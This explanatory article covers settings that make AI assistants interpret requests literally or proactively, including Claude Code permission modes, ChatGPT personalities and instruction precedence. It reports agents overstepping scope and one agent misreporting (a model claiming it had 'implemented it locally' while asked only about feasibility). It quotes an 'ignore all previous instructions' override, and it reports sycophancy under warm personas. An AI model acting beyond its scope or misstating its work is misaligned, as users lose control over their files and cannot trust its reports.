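# User settings for literal or proactive AI assistants

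## What a literal or proactive setting changes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude let users adjust how freely the assistant interprets their requests. A user can write preferences into a settings page, pick a tone from a menu, keep a file of rules in a software project, or choose a mode that fixes which actions need approval. These settings matter most when the assistant works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line, because an agent that misreads a request may change files, while a chat assistant only writes an unhelpful reply.

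Suppose a programmer types this to a coding agent: "Can you look at why the login test fails?" The agent reads the code and finds that someone renamed a field on the login form from "user" to "email", while the test still fills in "user". Two related tests, for sign-up and password reset, fail for the same reason. The agent could now do any of four things:

1. Explain the cause and stop.
2. Explain the cause and propose a fix, showing the line it would change.
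3. Change the line and report that the login test passes.
4. Change the line, then repair the two related tests as well.

All four are defensible. A programmer who suspects the rename was a mistake wants the explanation and would be annoyed if the assistant edited the test to match the new name, while one with a release due in an hour wants all three tests working and doesn't want a long explanation of the field names.

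Under a literal reading, the agent does what the words of a request ask for and no more, so here it only explains the failure. A proactive reading has it act on the goal the request seems to serve, including steps the user did not name. People who ask why a test fails usually want it to pass, so the agent makes it pass. Proposing a fix falls somewhere between, since the programmer did not ask for one but a proposal changes no files. Interpretive latitude is how far an assistant may go beyond the literal reading without checking with the user. An agent with little latitude stops at the explanation, while one with a lot repairs three tests and mentions the other two afterwards.

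Some researchers use "proactive" more narrowly. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) reserves the word for an agent that decides whether and when to act without an explicit prompt, and uses "autonomy" for acting without supervision. By this definition, an agent that noticed the broken test overnight and raised it in the morning would be proactive. A proactive reading, by contrast, applies to a request that somebody has already made.

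Vendors' guidance implies different responses to the login-test request for different models. Under a sample policy in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a model asked to diagnose something may inspect the code and report back, but not change it. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers developers a sample prompt for cases where the newer model stops too readily. The prompt treats "can you..." as an instruction to do the work. The programmer's sentence is both a request for a diagnosis and a "can you..." question. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that a user who asks whether Claude can "suggest some changes", hoping for edits, sometimes gets only suggestions.

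Agents misjudge such requests, at rates that vary considerably by model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 recorded coding sessions off partway through and had a second model play the user from there. In one test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still went beyond read-only work in 31 of the 100 sessions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. When asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek's model replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." The exact figures deserve some caution, because a DeepSeek model both played the user and judged the results, and all three agents were continuing work that Claude had begun. Even so, the gap between 31 and 6 is large given that the agents had identical starting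 points.

### Three choices inside one request

A literal or proactive setting can govern three separate choices: how much the assistant takes the request to cover, whether it asks or assumes when something is unclear, and whether it acts without approval. The login test shows how each can change while the others stay the same.

Suppose the agent may edit files freely and should make reasonable assumptions. With narrow coverage, it repairs only the login test, perhaps noting that the other two are broken, while with wide coverage it repairs all three. Anthropic's prompting guide has sample wording that addresses only coverage, including the rule that a bug fix does not need the surrounding code cleaned up. Such an instruction sets the scope of the job but doesn't affect whether the agent should stop to ask questions.

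Coverage is also the choice that users most often leave unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the boundary. It tests each scenario in two versions, identical except that one includes a block stating what the user has consented to. On Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removing the block raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1%. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a small folder, and a careless agent deletes the only copy of some production credentials along with the junk. The study kept only scenarios where a reckless agent would fall into more traps than a cautious one, so 17.1% is probably well above the rate in ordinary work. The comparison between versions is more useful than the rate itself, and removing the block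 increased out-of-scope actions for every model tested, across several products.

An agent limited to the login test and free to edit still can't be sure whether the rename was deliberate. If it was, the test is out of date and needs changing. If it was a slip, the test has caught a real bug, and the form should get its old field name back. An agent set to ask checks with the programmer and waits. An agent set to assume treats the rename as deliberate, edits the test and should mention the assumption. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", and much depends on how that phrase is read. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while keeping side effects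 under control.

The remaining choice is whether the user must approve the edit. The agent has decided to make one edit to one test, assuming that the rename was deliberate. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual permission mode stops before most file edits and waits for the user's consent. In a more permissive mode, the agent makes the same edit without asking. The agent interprets the request the same way in both modes, and the setting changes only the user's chance to intervene.

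A permission prompt halts the work until a person responds, as a clarifying question does, but it only requests approval for an action. A programmer can truthfully answer yes to "May I edit this file?" without knowing that the agent has guessed wrong about the rename. A user who reads the proposed edit closely may spot the bad guess, but nothing in the prompt itself indicates it.

The choices sometimes constrain each other in practice. If the user asks only for an explanation, the agent has no edit to submit for approval, so the permission mode hardly matters. If the user has to approve every command, a broad task becomes tedious. But a user can still coherently ask an agent to make sensible assumptions, change only one file, and show the edit first.

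The effect of any setting also depends on the model's default behavior, which changes between versions. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as proactive and persistent in multi-step tasks, and GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask questions where earlier models would have made assumptions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add files and abstractions nobody requested, while Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, does not infer requests the user did not make. Sonnet 5 is even more literal at lower "effort", a setting that ostensibly trades speed and cost against depth of thought. An instruction that corrected one model's habits may therefore overcorrect the next model's. For example, according to OpenAI, repeating phrases such as "ask first" throughout a prompt for GPT-5.6 can make it request approval for safe steps the user already expected.

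### Voice and manner of working

Tone is separate from all three choices, although product menus often put it near them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* defines "personality" as how the assistant sounds, including its warmth, formality and humor. It defines "collaboration style" as how the assistant works: when it asks questions, makes assumptions and checks its work, how proactive it is, and how it handles risk.

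A warmer assistant doesn't necessarily take more initiative. It could greet the programmer kindly, explain the renamed field with a helpful analogy, and leave every file alone. A curt assistant could rewrite three tests and report the change briefly. Friendliness is therefore the wrong setting to turn up for someone who wants an agent that gets more done.

Several products let users change an assistant's style without changing the quality of its work, at least according to their documentation. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that its sliders for traits such as warmth and emoji use adjust the "vibe" and leave capabilities the same. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* says that a request for Python code under the Friendly personality still returns plain functional code, without the chatty manner. Claude Code has output styles, which are selectable sets of instructions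 on how the agent responds and works. Anthropic's *Output styles* says that the Concise style shortens messages but keeps the engineering work as thorough as before.

A setting meant to change an assistant's tone can also change how proactive it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide contains a sample block headed "Personality" that tells the model to prefer making progress over stopping for clarification, which the guide itself defines as collaboration style. A developer who copies the block for its tone also gets an agent that asks fewer questions. A similar effect is less visible in Claude Code. Where Claude Code runs its full system prompt, a custom output style removes the built-in software engineering instructions unless the user sets an option to keep them. Those instructions include guidance on how to scope changes, so a user who writes a custom style only to change the tone may also alter how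 much the agent takes on.

### Four families of settings

Most of these controls add text to what the model reads. Before a user's first message, the product gives the model a system prompt, which Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* describes as the initial set of instructions that shapes behavior throughout a conversation. The product's developer usually writes it, and the user may never see it. Users can add standing instructions, such as "Always explain before you edit," which apply to every request in a session, project or account until somebody changes them.

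The settings fall into four groups. Their locations come from OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code as of November 2026. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* covers the settings page in the top row.

| Family | Where the user finds it | What it contains | Which choice it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | ChatGPT on the web: Settings, then Personalization | Preferences in the user's own words | Coverage and asking, if the user writes about them; approval only as a request to the model |
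| Personality and style controls | ChatGPT: the "Base style and tone" menu and characteristics, under Personalization. Claude Code: the `/output-style` command | Ready-made instructions on tone, length and format; some output styles also cover manner of working | Usually none of the three; Claude Code's Proactive style governs asking |
| Rules files | A text file in the software project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Facts about the project and instructions for working in it | Coverage and asking; approval only as a request to the model |
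| Permission modes | Claude Code in a terminal: Shift+Tab | Rules for which actions run without the user's consent | Approval; some modes affect asking too |

Permission modes are largely enforced by software outside the model, regardless of the model's output. The other kinds of settings are advisory and depend on the model following their text.

Claude Code also separates these choices in one setting and combines them in another. Its Proactive output style has the agent start work at once and make reasonable assumptions about routine decisions, but doesn't change the permission mode. A programmer who combines it with Manual mode gets an agent that assumes the rename was deliberate and decides on an edit, but waits for approval before changing the file. In auto mode, a second model replaces the user in reviewing actions before they run, and Claude Code also nudges the agent to keep going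 without asking clarifying questions. Someone who switches to auto mode to avoid permission prompts may therefore also lose the one useful interruption, the question about the rename.

Whether any of this helps the programmer with the broken test depends on users as well as models. One question is whether users write instructions about initiative or mostly about tone and formatting, and whether they ever leave the default mode. Another is whether models follow those instructions, especially late in a long session, when the instruction is far back in the conversation. The hardest question is whether a stated setting serves the user better than the assistant's own inference. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is better at inferring a user's goal and the intended level of work from context, so developers often don't need to prescribe every step. The company still advises them to state approval boundaries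 and to name the ambiguities that should trigger a question.

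## How a setting reaches the model and which instruction wins

Suppose the programmer with the broken login test is tired of questions and types `/output-style proactive` into Claude Code. The command saves the choice in a settings file inside the project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then sends the Proactive style's instructions to the model with every request, starting with the next message. The model itself doesn't change, so any change in behavior comes from these instructions, which favor starting work over asking.

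The extra text is one part of a much longer input. Output styles go into the system prompt, as Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* explains. The project's CLAUDE.md file comes next, in its own user message. After that, the input contains the conversation so far, the contents of any files the agent has opened, and the programmer's latest request. The model processes all of this together and produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as editing a file or running a command.

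A product's system prompt may favor literal or proactive behavior before the user changes any settings. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) compares the system prompts of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code's prompt has always described the model as an interactive tool or agent that helps the user. Codex's has long described it as "a coding agent", although the GPT-5.3-Codex version adds some language about collaboration. nilenso thinks this description matters because it opens every set of instructions. That is plausible, but the wording alone can't show how much it affects behavior.

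Claude Code checks each tool call against the permission mode and any rules about particular tools or commands, then runs it, blocks it or asks the user. In Manual mode, it asks the user before making the edit to the login test, regardless of the model's confidence in the edit.

### Advisory and enforced settings

Output styles, custom instructions and rules files are advisory, meaning they work only if the model follows them. Anthropic describes an output style as an instruction that Claude follows, "so nothing enforces it." Software outside the model applies an enforced setting, regardless of what the model does.

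A team can often write the same restriction as a line in CLAUDE.md or as a permission rule. If CLAUDE.md contains the line "Never push directly to main", the model should avoid publishing changes to the project's main branch, but it may overlook the line or make an exception. If the team writes a deny rule for the command instead, Claude Code blocks the command in every permission mode. Anthropic recommends permission rules for blocking tools, commands and file paths, and CLAUDE.md for code style and general behavior. For anything that has to happen at a fixed point, such as a check before every commit, it recommends a hook, a shell command that Claude Code runs automatically.

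Software can enforce a setting only through events it can recognize. Claude Code can detect an attempt to edit a file, but it can't easily detect that the agent has assumed the rename was deliberate, because an assumption produces no tool call of its own. Approval is therefore the easiest of the three choices in a request to enforce. Software can limit coverage roughly, for instance by blocking edits outside one folder. Whether the agent asks a question when needed depends almost entirely on advisory text.

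Some settings combine enforced controls with advisory instructions. In auto mode, the model that reviews actions can block a tool call, and the agent can't overrule it. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, but that is only an instruction. The Proactive style tells the agent to check with the user before it deletes data or changes a shared or production system, which is advisory too. Users who need a guarantee can add a permission rule or a hook.

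### The order of authority

When two advisory settings conflict, the model has to work out which one to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by where they come from. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI lists five levels, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Root:** rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets, either in the Model Spec or in a system message.
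3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever built the application on OpenAI's model.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using it.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.

Quoted text, attached files and the output of tools have no authority by default, although a higher-level instruction can delegate some to them.

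Under this order, a developer's instructions can override a user's preference for more initiative. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up as a math tutor that gives hints but never full solutions. A student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints because the developer outranks the student.

An instruction's level of authority depends on the message that contains it. The weight of a setting therefore depends partly on where the product puts its text, which users generally can't see. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts custom instructions among the product features around the model, which the Spec does not try to describe.

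A later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts the earlier message or makes it irrelevant. If the programmer has a standing instruction to explain before editing and then types "just fix it", the model should fix it, provided both count as user instructions. If the explain-first rule came from the developer, it still holds. When the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant. An old instruction can also disappear without any conflict. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the product cuts it down, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed.

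Specific instructions often come later than general ones, which gives them some advantage. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files from the broadest scope to the narrowest, so the model reads a programmer's personal instructions for all projects before the instructions for the current project. Anthropic says that project rules get higher priority because they load after a user's personal rules. But Claude Code joins the files without deleting anything, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. A programmer who wants a project to be an exception to a personal rule is safer saying so in the project's file than relying on the order.

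OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec after the October 2025 edition, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The December update added principles for users under 18. The August update clarified how models should handle false premises, removed guidance written for older models, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither entry mentions a change to the five levels, which date from September 2025.

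OpenAI trains its models to follow this whole order but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. A model may therefore rank advisory instructions incorrectly.

### When the instructions leave something out

Most requests are underspecified rather than in conflict with other instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an error message, presumably hoping for an explanation, or code with its test failures, presumably hoping for a fix. The assistant should try to infer the intent from context. If it's still unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. Agents should be more cautious, to limit the expected harm from irreversible mistakes.

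By this standard, the agent with the login test could reasonably edit one line and mention its assumption about the rename, since the edit is easy to undo. It should ask before deleting the old field from a production database. OpenAI also prohibits the assistant from pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user describes trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest a message to the colleague but must never send one.

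For longer tasks, the Model Spec requires a shared "scope of autonomy" that defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the assistant must pause for clarification or approval. The scope therefore addresses all three choices from the login test. The assistant must stay within it even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest, but may ask for a wider scope. OpenAI also doesn't want the scope to be too narrow, because people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything.

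A product setting can establish part of the scope. In another of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT is connected to a coding app with an "auto-apply code" option switched on, and the user asks for a fix to a memory leak. The model should make the change directly in the editor without asking whether to show the code first, because the setting already covers that choice. The setting does not permit the model to fix other functions.

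### Which permission mode a session starts in

Claude Code's settings follow an order that ordinary program code applies, so the outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgment. For a new session in a terminal, Anthropic gives three places that can determine the permission mode, and Claude Code uses the first that applies:

1. a flag in the command that starts the session, such as `--permission-mode plan`
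2. the `permissions.defaultMode` value in a settings file
3. the built-in default, which in recent versions is auto mode for interactive sessions

When a setting has different values in different places, the highest-ranked value applies. Anthropic ranks an organization's managed settings highest, followed by settings passed on the command line, the user's private settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and finally the user's personal settings for all projects. A programmer who has chosen Manual mode in the personal file will therefore start in a different mode if a project's shared file specifies one. To restore Manual mode in that project alone, the programmer can set it in the private project file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, which outranks the shared file.

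Many people would expect roughly the reverse from a personal preference. This order makes sense for a team that wants everyone to work the same way, but a choice made once for "all projects" has the lowest priority.

As an exception, Claude Code ignores `auto` and `bypassPermissions` (a mode that skips nearly all permission checks) when they appear in either of a project's two settings files. One likely reason is to prevent somebody else's project from turning off permission prompts for a programmer who downloads it. Before version 2.1.257, `bypassPermissions` took effect from any settings file.

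When Claude Code ignores `auto` in a project file, it falls back to the built-in default and skips the user's personal file. If the built-in default is also auto mode, a session could start in auto mode even though the programmer had chosen Manual in their personal file. A command-line flag avoids this problem because it takes precedence over all the files.

Lists work differently from single values. If several files list actions that need no approval, Claude Code combines the lists, so adding a personal list doesn't cancel the team's. A user who selects "Yes, and don't ask again" may still keep getting the prompt, because a rule elsewhere that requires asking outranks the new approval.

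### Settings that fail without a warning

A setting can also fail to reach the model, often with no error message. These cases come from Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, including its pages on settings and CLAUDE.md.

| What the user does | What happens | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Writes `explanatory` instead of `Explanatory` as the output style in a settings file | The session uses the Default style | `/output-style` on its own marks the current style |
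| Misspells a field name at the top of a custom style | Claude Code ignores the field | Checking the spelling by hand |
| Sets `auto` as the starting mode in a project file | The value has no effect | The status bar shows the actual mode |
| Leaves a syntax error in a personal or project settings file, then runs Claude Code from a script with `-p` | Claude Code skips the file and continues | `claude doctor` lists what it dropped |
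| Edits CLAUDE.md during a session | The model keeps working from the old text | `/compact`, opening the file through `/memory`, or a new session |

The `keep-coding-instructions` field keeps Claude Code's engineering guidance in a custom style. If the user misspells it by leaving off the final "s", the system prompt loses that guidance. The style still loads and the tone changes as expected, so the user has good reason to think that the style works.

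A setting can also fail to reach the model when Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, a separate instance of the model with its own system prompt. Output styles do not apply to subagents, except for a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation and system prompt. If the programmer has written an output style with an instruction to ask about ambiguous changes, an ordinary subagent given the two related login tests will not receive that instruction.

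The `/status` command shows which settings files Claude Code has loaded, but it doesn't show which file supplied a given value. A user may still have to open each file to find out why a session started in the wrong mode.

### Manual mode and "proceed without asking"

A user can get all these details right and still not see every instruction in force. Elliot Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* (July 2026) describes a week of growing frustration with Claude Code, which kept reading far too much into prompts and starting work that Milco had neither requested nor approved. Milco had Manual mode on by default. When Milco tried to find out why the agent behaved this way, it produced a paragraph that Milco identifies as part of Claude Code's system prompt.

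According to the paragraph, the agent is operating autonomously and the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task", so questions such as "Shall I…?" will block the work. The agent should proceed with reversible actions that follow from the original request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. It may offer follow-ups once the task is done, but should not ask permission beforehand. The premise was false in Milco's sessions, since Milco was watching and could answer.

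Milco then asked Claude on an enterprise work account whether its prompt contained the paragraph, and Claude said it did not. A text search of the Claude Code program file found the wording in two places. Milco inferred from this that Claude Code adds the paragraph only under certain configurations, and guessed that Anthropic might be withholding it from enterprise accounts or testing it on some users.

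The search is good evidence that the text ships with the product, and Milco printed the command so that others could repeat it. But the search can't show which sessions receive the text. For that, Milco relied on the agent's report of its own prompt, and such reports can be wrong. The idea that Claude Code adds the paragraph conditionally is still credible, since Piebald AI's *claude code system prompts*, a third-party catalogue, describes large portions of the prompt as depending on the environment and configuration. The post offers less support for the claim that the paragraph caused the bad behavior, because Milco did not compare sessions with and without it.

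Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the post, and it states in its settings documentation that Claude Code's system prompt isn't published. But in the Chinese edition of *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic suggests that developers add a reminder to autonomous pipelines, and this reminder begins with the same sentences Milco found. Anthropic suggests it because the model occasionally stops too early deep into a long session. It may announce an action without carrying it out, or ask for permission when it already has enough information to continue.

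Those sentences are true and useful in a pipeline that runs overnight, where a question at 2 a.m. would leave the job idle until morning. In an interactive session they are inaccurate, and they discourage questions that the user is there to answer. It is unclear why Anthropic would include them in such a session, though an obvious possibility is that it wants to prevent the same early stopping.

Manual mode and the paragraph can both apply at once because the paragraph affects what the model writes before it attempts an action, while Manual mode affects what Claude Code does with the attempt. On the login test, the programmer would get a chance to approve the edit but no question about the rename, the same result as with the Proactive style in Manual mode.

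The programmer can still refuse the edit, but by then the agent may have spent several minutes reading files and planning around a wrong assumption, and the prompt shows only the next step of that plan. This fits Milco's complaint about an agent that set off in unapproved directions even with manual approval on. Anthropic recommends the Proactive style to people who want more autonomous behavior in a mode that still prompts them, but Milco had chosen only the prompts.

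To fix this, Milco added a section to a personal CLAUDE.md file that applies to every project. The section quotes the paragraph, declares it void, and states that the user is watching and can answer at any moment. It also requires the agent to refer every technical decision with "more than one defensible resolution" to the user. On the login test, this would cover the rename, but it could also cover the name of a variable.

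The CLAUDE.md fix is advisory, like the system prompt text it is meant to cancel. It reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee strict compliance with CLAUDE.md, especially where instructions conflict. A user can add the correction to the system prompt itself with the `--append-system-prompt` flag, but has to do so each time Claude Code starts. Milco called the CLAUDE.md section a temporary patch and did not report whether it worked.

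## Custom instructions and personality controls in chat assistants

Milco's fix for an overeager agent was a paragraph of plain text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users write similar instructions, and ChatGPT also has menus for changing how the assistant sounds. Users can specify in the written instructions when the assistant should guess and when it should ask, but they mostly can't do this through the menus.

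### What ChatGPT lets users set

ChatGPT's custom instructions are free text that the user enters under Personalization after switching on "Enable customization". OpenAI allows 1,500 characters, roughly 250 words, on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 characters on the other plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, edits apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, but another answer on the same page limits them to future conversations. A new chat is therefore safer for testing an edit. Temporary chats are unsuitable by default because they have ignored custom instructions and memory since August 2026, unless personalized. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe this personalization option, which the user has to choose at the start of the chat.

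The "Base style and tone" menu offers a Default personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A personality is largely a ready-made system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the prompt for a seventh option, Nerdy, which told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. In November 2025, the company had renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient and added three options, according to SD Times' *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities to give users more*.

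Characteristics are finer adjustments on top of the personality. OpenAI introduced them on December 19, 2025, with settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users can set each to more, less or default, as described in Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025).

OpenAI says that responses should keep the same length and completeness when a user turns warmth or enthusiasm down. It doesn't say the same about turning them up. In its example, a request for interview tips, the less warm answer includes advice to research the company and confirm the logistics, which the warmer answer omits. These short help-page illustrations are weak evidence of how the product behaves, but they show how advice can change along with tone.

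The personality examples also differ in substance. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, Efficient answers "Possible but limited" and Candid answers "not really".

### How the settings combine

OpenAI says personalities, custom instructions and saved memories work alongside each other, and gives only a few rules for conflicts. Instructions in the current conversation can adjust or obscure the personality. A saved memory, a detail ChatGPT keeps for later chats, may override it. If a user picks Quirky but has a saved memory about preferring serious, professional answers, little of the quirkiness may remain. OpenAI doesn't appear to say what happens when a memory contradicts a custom instruction.

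ChatGPT may save memories that the user did not ask it to save. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT and found that only 4.64% came from a direct user command. The system extracted the rest from conversations on its own. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's help pages did not explain how ChatGPT selects memories from past chats or combines several of them.

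Since May 2026, a ChatGPT control called "memory sources" has shown some of the saved memories and past chats used to personalize an answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). If a user's chosen personality has little visible effect, it is probably worth checking these sources before rewriting the instructions.

### Claude and Gemini

Claude's chat app used to have a menu of styles, including Concise, Explanatory, Formal and Learning, and users could add their own. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, the company is replacing them with skills, which users enable in their account and can call up with a slash command. Custom styles move over automatically, so a style named "concise pirate" becomes `/concise-pirate-style`. Concise, Explanatory and Formal disappear, while Learning becomes a skill that users can install. The change doesn't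 affect Claude Code's output styles, which are a separate feature.

Migrated styles are off until the user enables them under Customize, then Skills. Someone who had written "ask before assuming" into a custom style could lose that instruction without noticing. Anthropic suggests Claude's account-wide instructions as an alternative. They apply to every conversation, so they suit a rule about initiative better than a skill the user must remember to activate. Claude's projects can also have their own instructions, for rules that apply to only one piece of work.

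According to a comparison in *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025), Gemini and Grok both supported custom instructions in late 2025. Google also lets users build "Gems", customized versions of Gemini for particular purposes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs, ChatGPT's nearest equivalent, and move their instructions into plugins, which can also connect ChatGPT to other apps.

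### Which controls can set initiative

The table compares these controls by the three choices from the login test.

| Control | Coverage | Asking or assuming | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions in ChatGPT; account and project instructions in Claude | Yes, if the user writes about it | Yes, if the user writes about it | Only as a request to the model |
| Custom Claude style, now a skill | Yes, if the text covers it and the skill is active | Same | Only as a request to the model |
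| ChatGPT personality | No | Slightly | No |
| ChatGPT Characteristics | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT plugin permissions | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI tells users to expect "an occasional clarifying question or two" from ChatGPT's Friendly personality when that would improve the guidance. The Efficient personality gives a direct answer first. A user who switches from Friendly to Efficient to get shorter replies may also get fewer questions, though no published experiment seems to have measured this.

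A separate setting under Plugins controls when ChatGPT asks for approval, and the default is "Allow low-risk actions". For health data, this lets ChatGPT consult connected records whenever they are relevant, but it should check with the user before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. When OpenAI extended this default to new health connections in September 2026, it reported that more than 70% of its Health users already let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. That figure concerns reading data in a single feature, so it doesn't show that people would let ChatGPT send messages unprompted. The Apple Messages plugin asks the user to approve both the message and the recipients by default.

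### Rewriting "be proactive"

An instruction to "be proactive" doesn't specify what extra work the assistant should do or whether it should ask questions first. Suppose a tenant pastes in an email to their landlord about a broken boiler and asks ChatGPT to shorten it. A proactive assistant might shorten the email, add a paragraph on tenants' rights and draft a complaint to the local council. It might also ask five questions before starting.

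These three sentences are more useful:

> If a detail is missing and a wrong guess would be easy to fix, choose the likeliest option and tell me what you assumed. If two readings of my request would lead to very different results, ask me one question before you start. Change only what I ask you to change, and don't send, book, buy or delete anything until I say yes.

The tenant hasn't said how short the email should be, but a wrong guess is easy to fix, so the assistant can cut the email by half and say so. If the email asks for a repair and a rent reduction, and a short version has room to argue for only one, the assistant should ask which matters more. It shouldn't write the complaint to the council.

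The three sentences total about 340 characters, less than a quarter of the limit on a free plan. They still leave the model to judge which mistakes are easy to fix, and the instruction not to send anything can't block sending. If the tenant has connected an email account, they should also check the plugin permissions.

OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests the shorter custom instruction "Ask clarifying questions if requirements are unclear". This instruction covers only asking. Because almost every request is unclear in some respect, a model that took it literally would ask the tenant how short the email should be.

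### How many people use these settings

No company figure or survey from 2025 or 2026 gives a reliable share of users who write custom instructions or change a preset. The closest company figure is OpenAI's report that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses. This figure counts responses, not users, so a few heavy users could raise it considerably, and it covers only one of several alternatives to Default.

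In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,071 people in the US and UK who had experience with social AI, which they define to include ChatGPT. They asked whether each person had personalized "an AI companion" in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions or by creating a character. About one in five (213) said yes. The share among all users could be much lower or somewhat higher, because the sample came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and included only people who had experience with these products. The word "companion" may also have kept people who had only told ChatGPT to be brief at work from answering yes.

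Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked ChatGPT users to copy their custom instructions into a survey but did not report how many had any. The survey also invited participants to fill in the instructions on the spot if they wanted to use them, so even the raw data would mix existing instructions with new ones.

### What people write and whether they keep it

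Skjuve and colleagues analyzed answers from 169 people who had customized an AI, 63% of whom used OpenAI products. The most common motive was to get more useful practical help (83%), followed by emotional support or companionship (40%), trust and reliability (24%), and more pushback (19%). Smaller groups wanted to adjust how human the AI seemed, make it more playful, or have it reflect their own way of thinking. The researchers caution that these percentages only indicate how common each theme was.

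None of the seven themes is about when the assistant should act and when it should ask. People may have had such preferences and counted them as practical help, since many wanted to spend less time repeating and correcting their prompts. But one participant complained that the AI kept ending paragraphs with unwanted offers such as "if you like I can...", even after being told to stop.

For *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 128 custom instructions from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Claude, and identified several theories that users seemed to hold about how models work. The most common was that a model has bad habits the user must switch off. One user wrote "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level", and another used capital letters to ban American units. Other users told the model to act as an expert in whatever subject came up, or defined numbered settings,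 such as a verbosity scale from 1 to 3. The sample probably overstates how elaborate custom instructions usually are, because it contains only comments longer than 100 characters, from people keen enough to share their instructions.

The numbered settings often fail, even though they look precise. When Clark, Bai and Mitra tested 65 instructions from this collection on GPT-5 Chat, the elaborate schemes for switching between modes often didn't work. One user had specified short answers to any question in parentheses, and the model sometimes gave long ones anyway. When the latest message conflicted with a standing instruction, the model tended to follow the message. For example, it wrote three paragraphs on request despite a setting for concise answers. Most users would presumably want that, but those who want a rule to override their own later requests need to write that into the rule.

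About 70% of Skjuve's participants changed their customization after first finishing it, usually because the results disappointed them. About 41% involved the AI in the process, for instance by asking it to improve a draft of the instructions. The study didn't measure how long people kept each version. It probably underrepresents people who wrote short instructions once and forgot about them, since participants had to be willing to answer 18 questions about customizing an AI.

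### Side effects of warmth and personal details

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas on 13 open-weight models. Agreeable personas made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to validate the user's opinions. The effect was notably larger for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B than for Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. Some models were less sycophantic with an explicit persona than with a generic prompt.

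The largest of these models had 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Still, anyone who asks for a warm assistant can easily apply the study's suggested safeguard by adding "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy".

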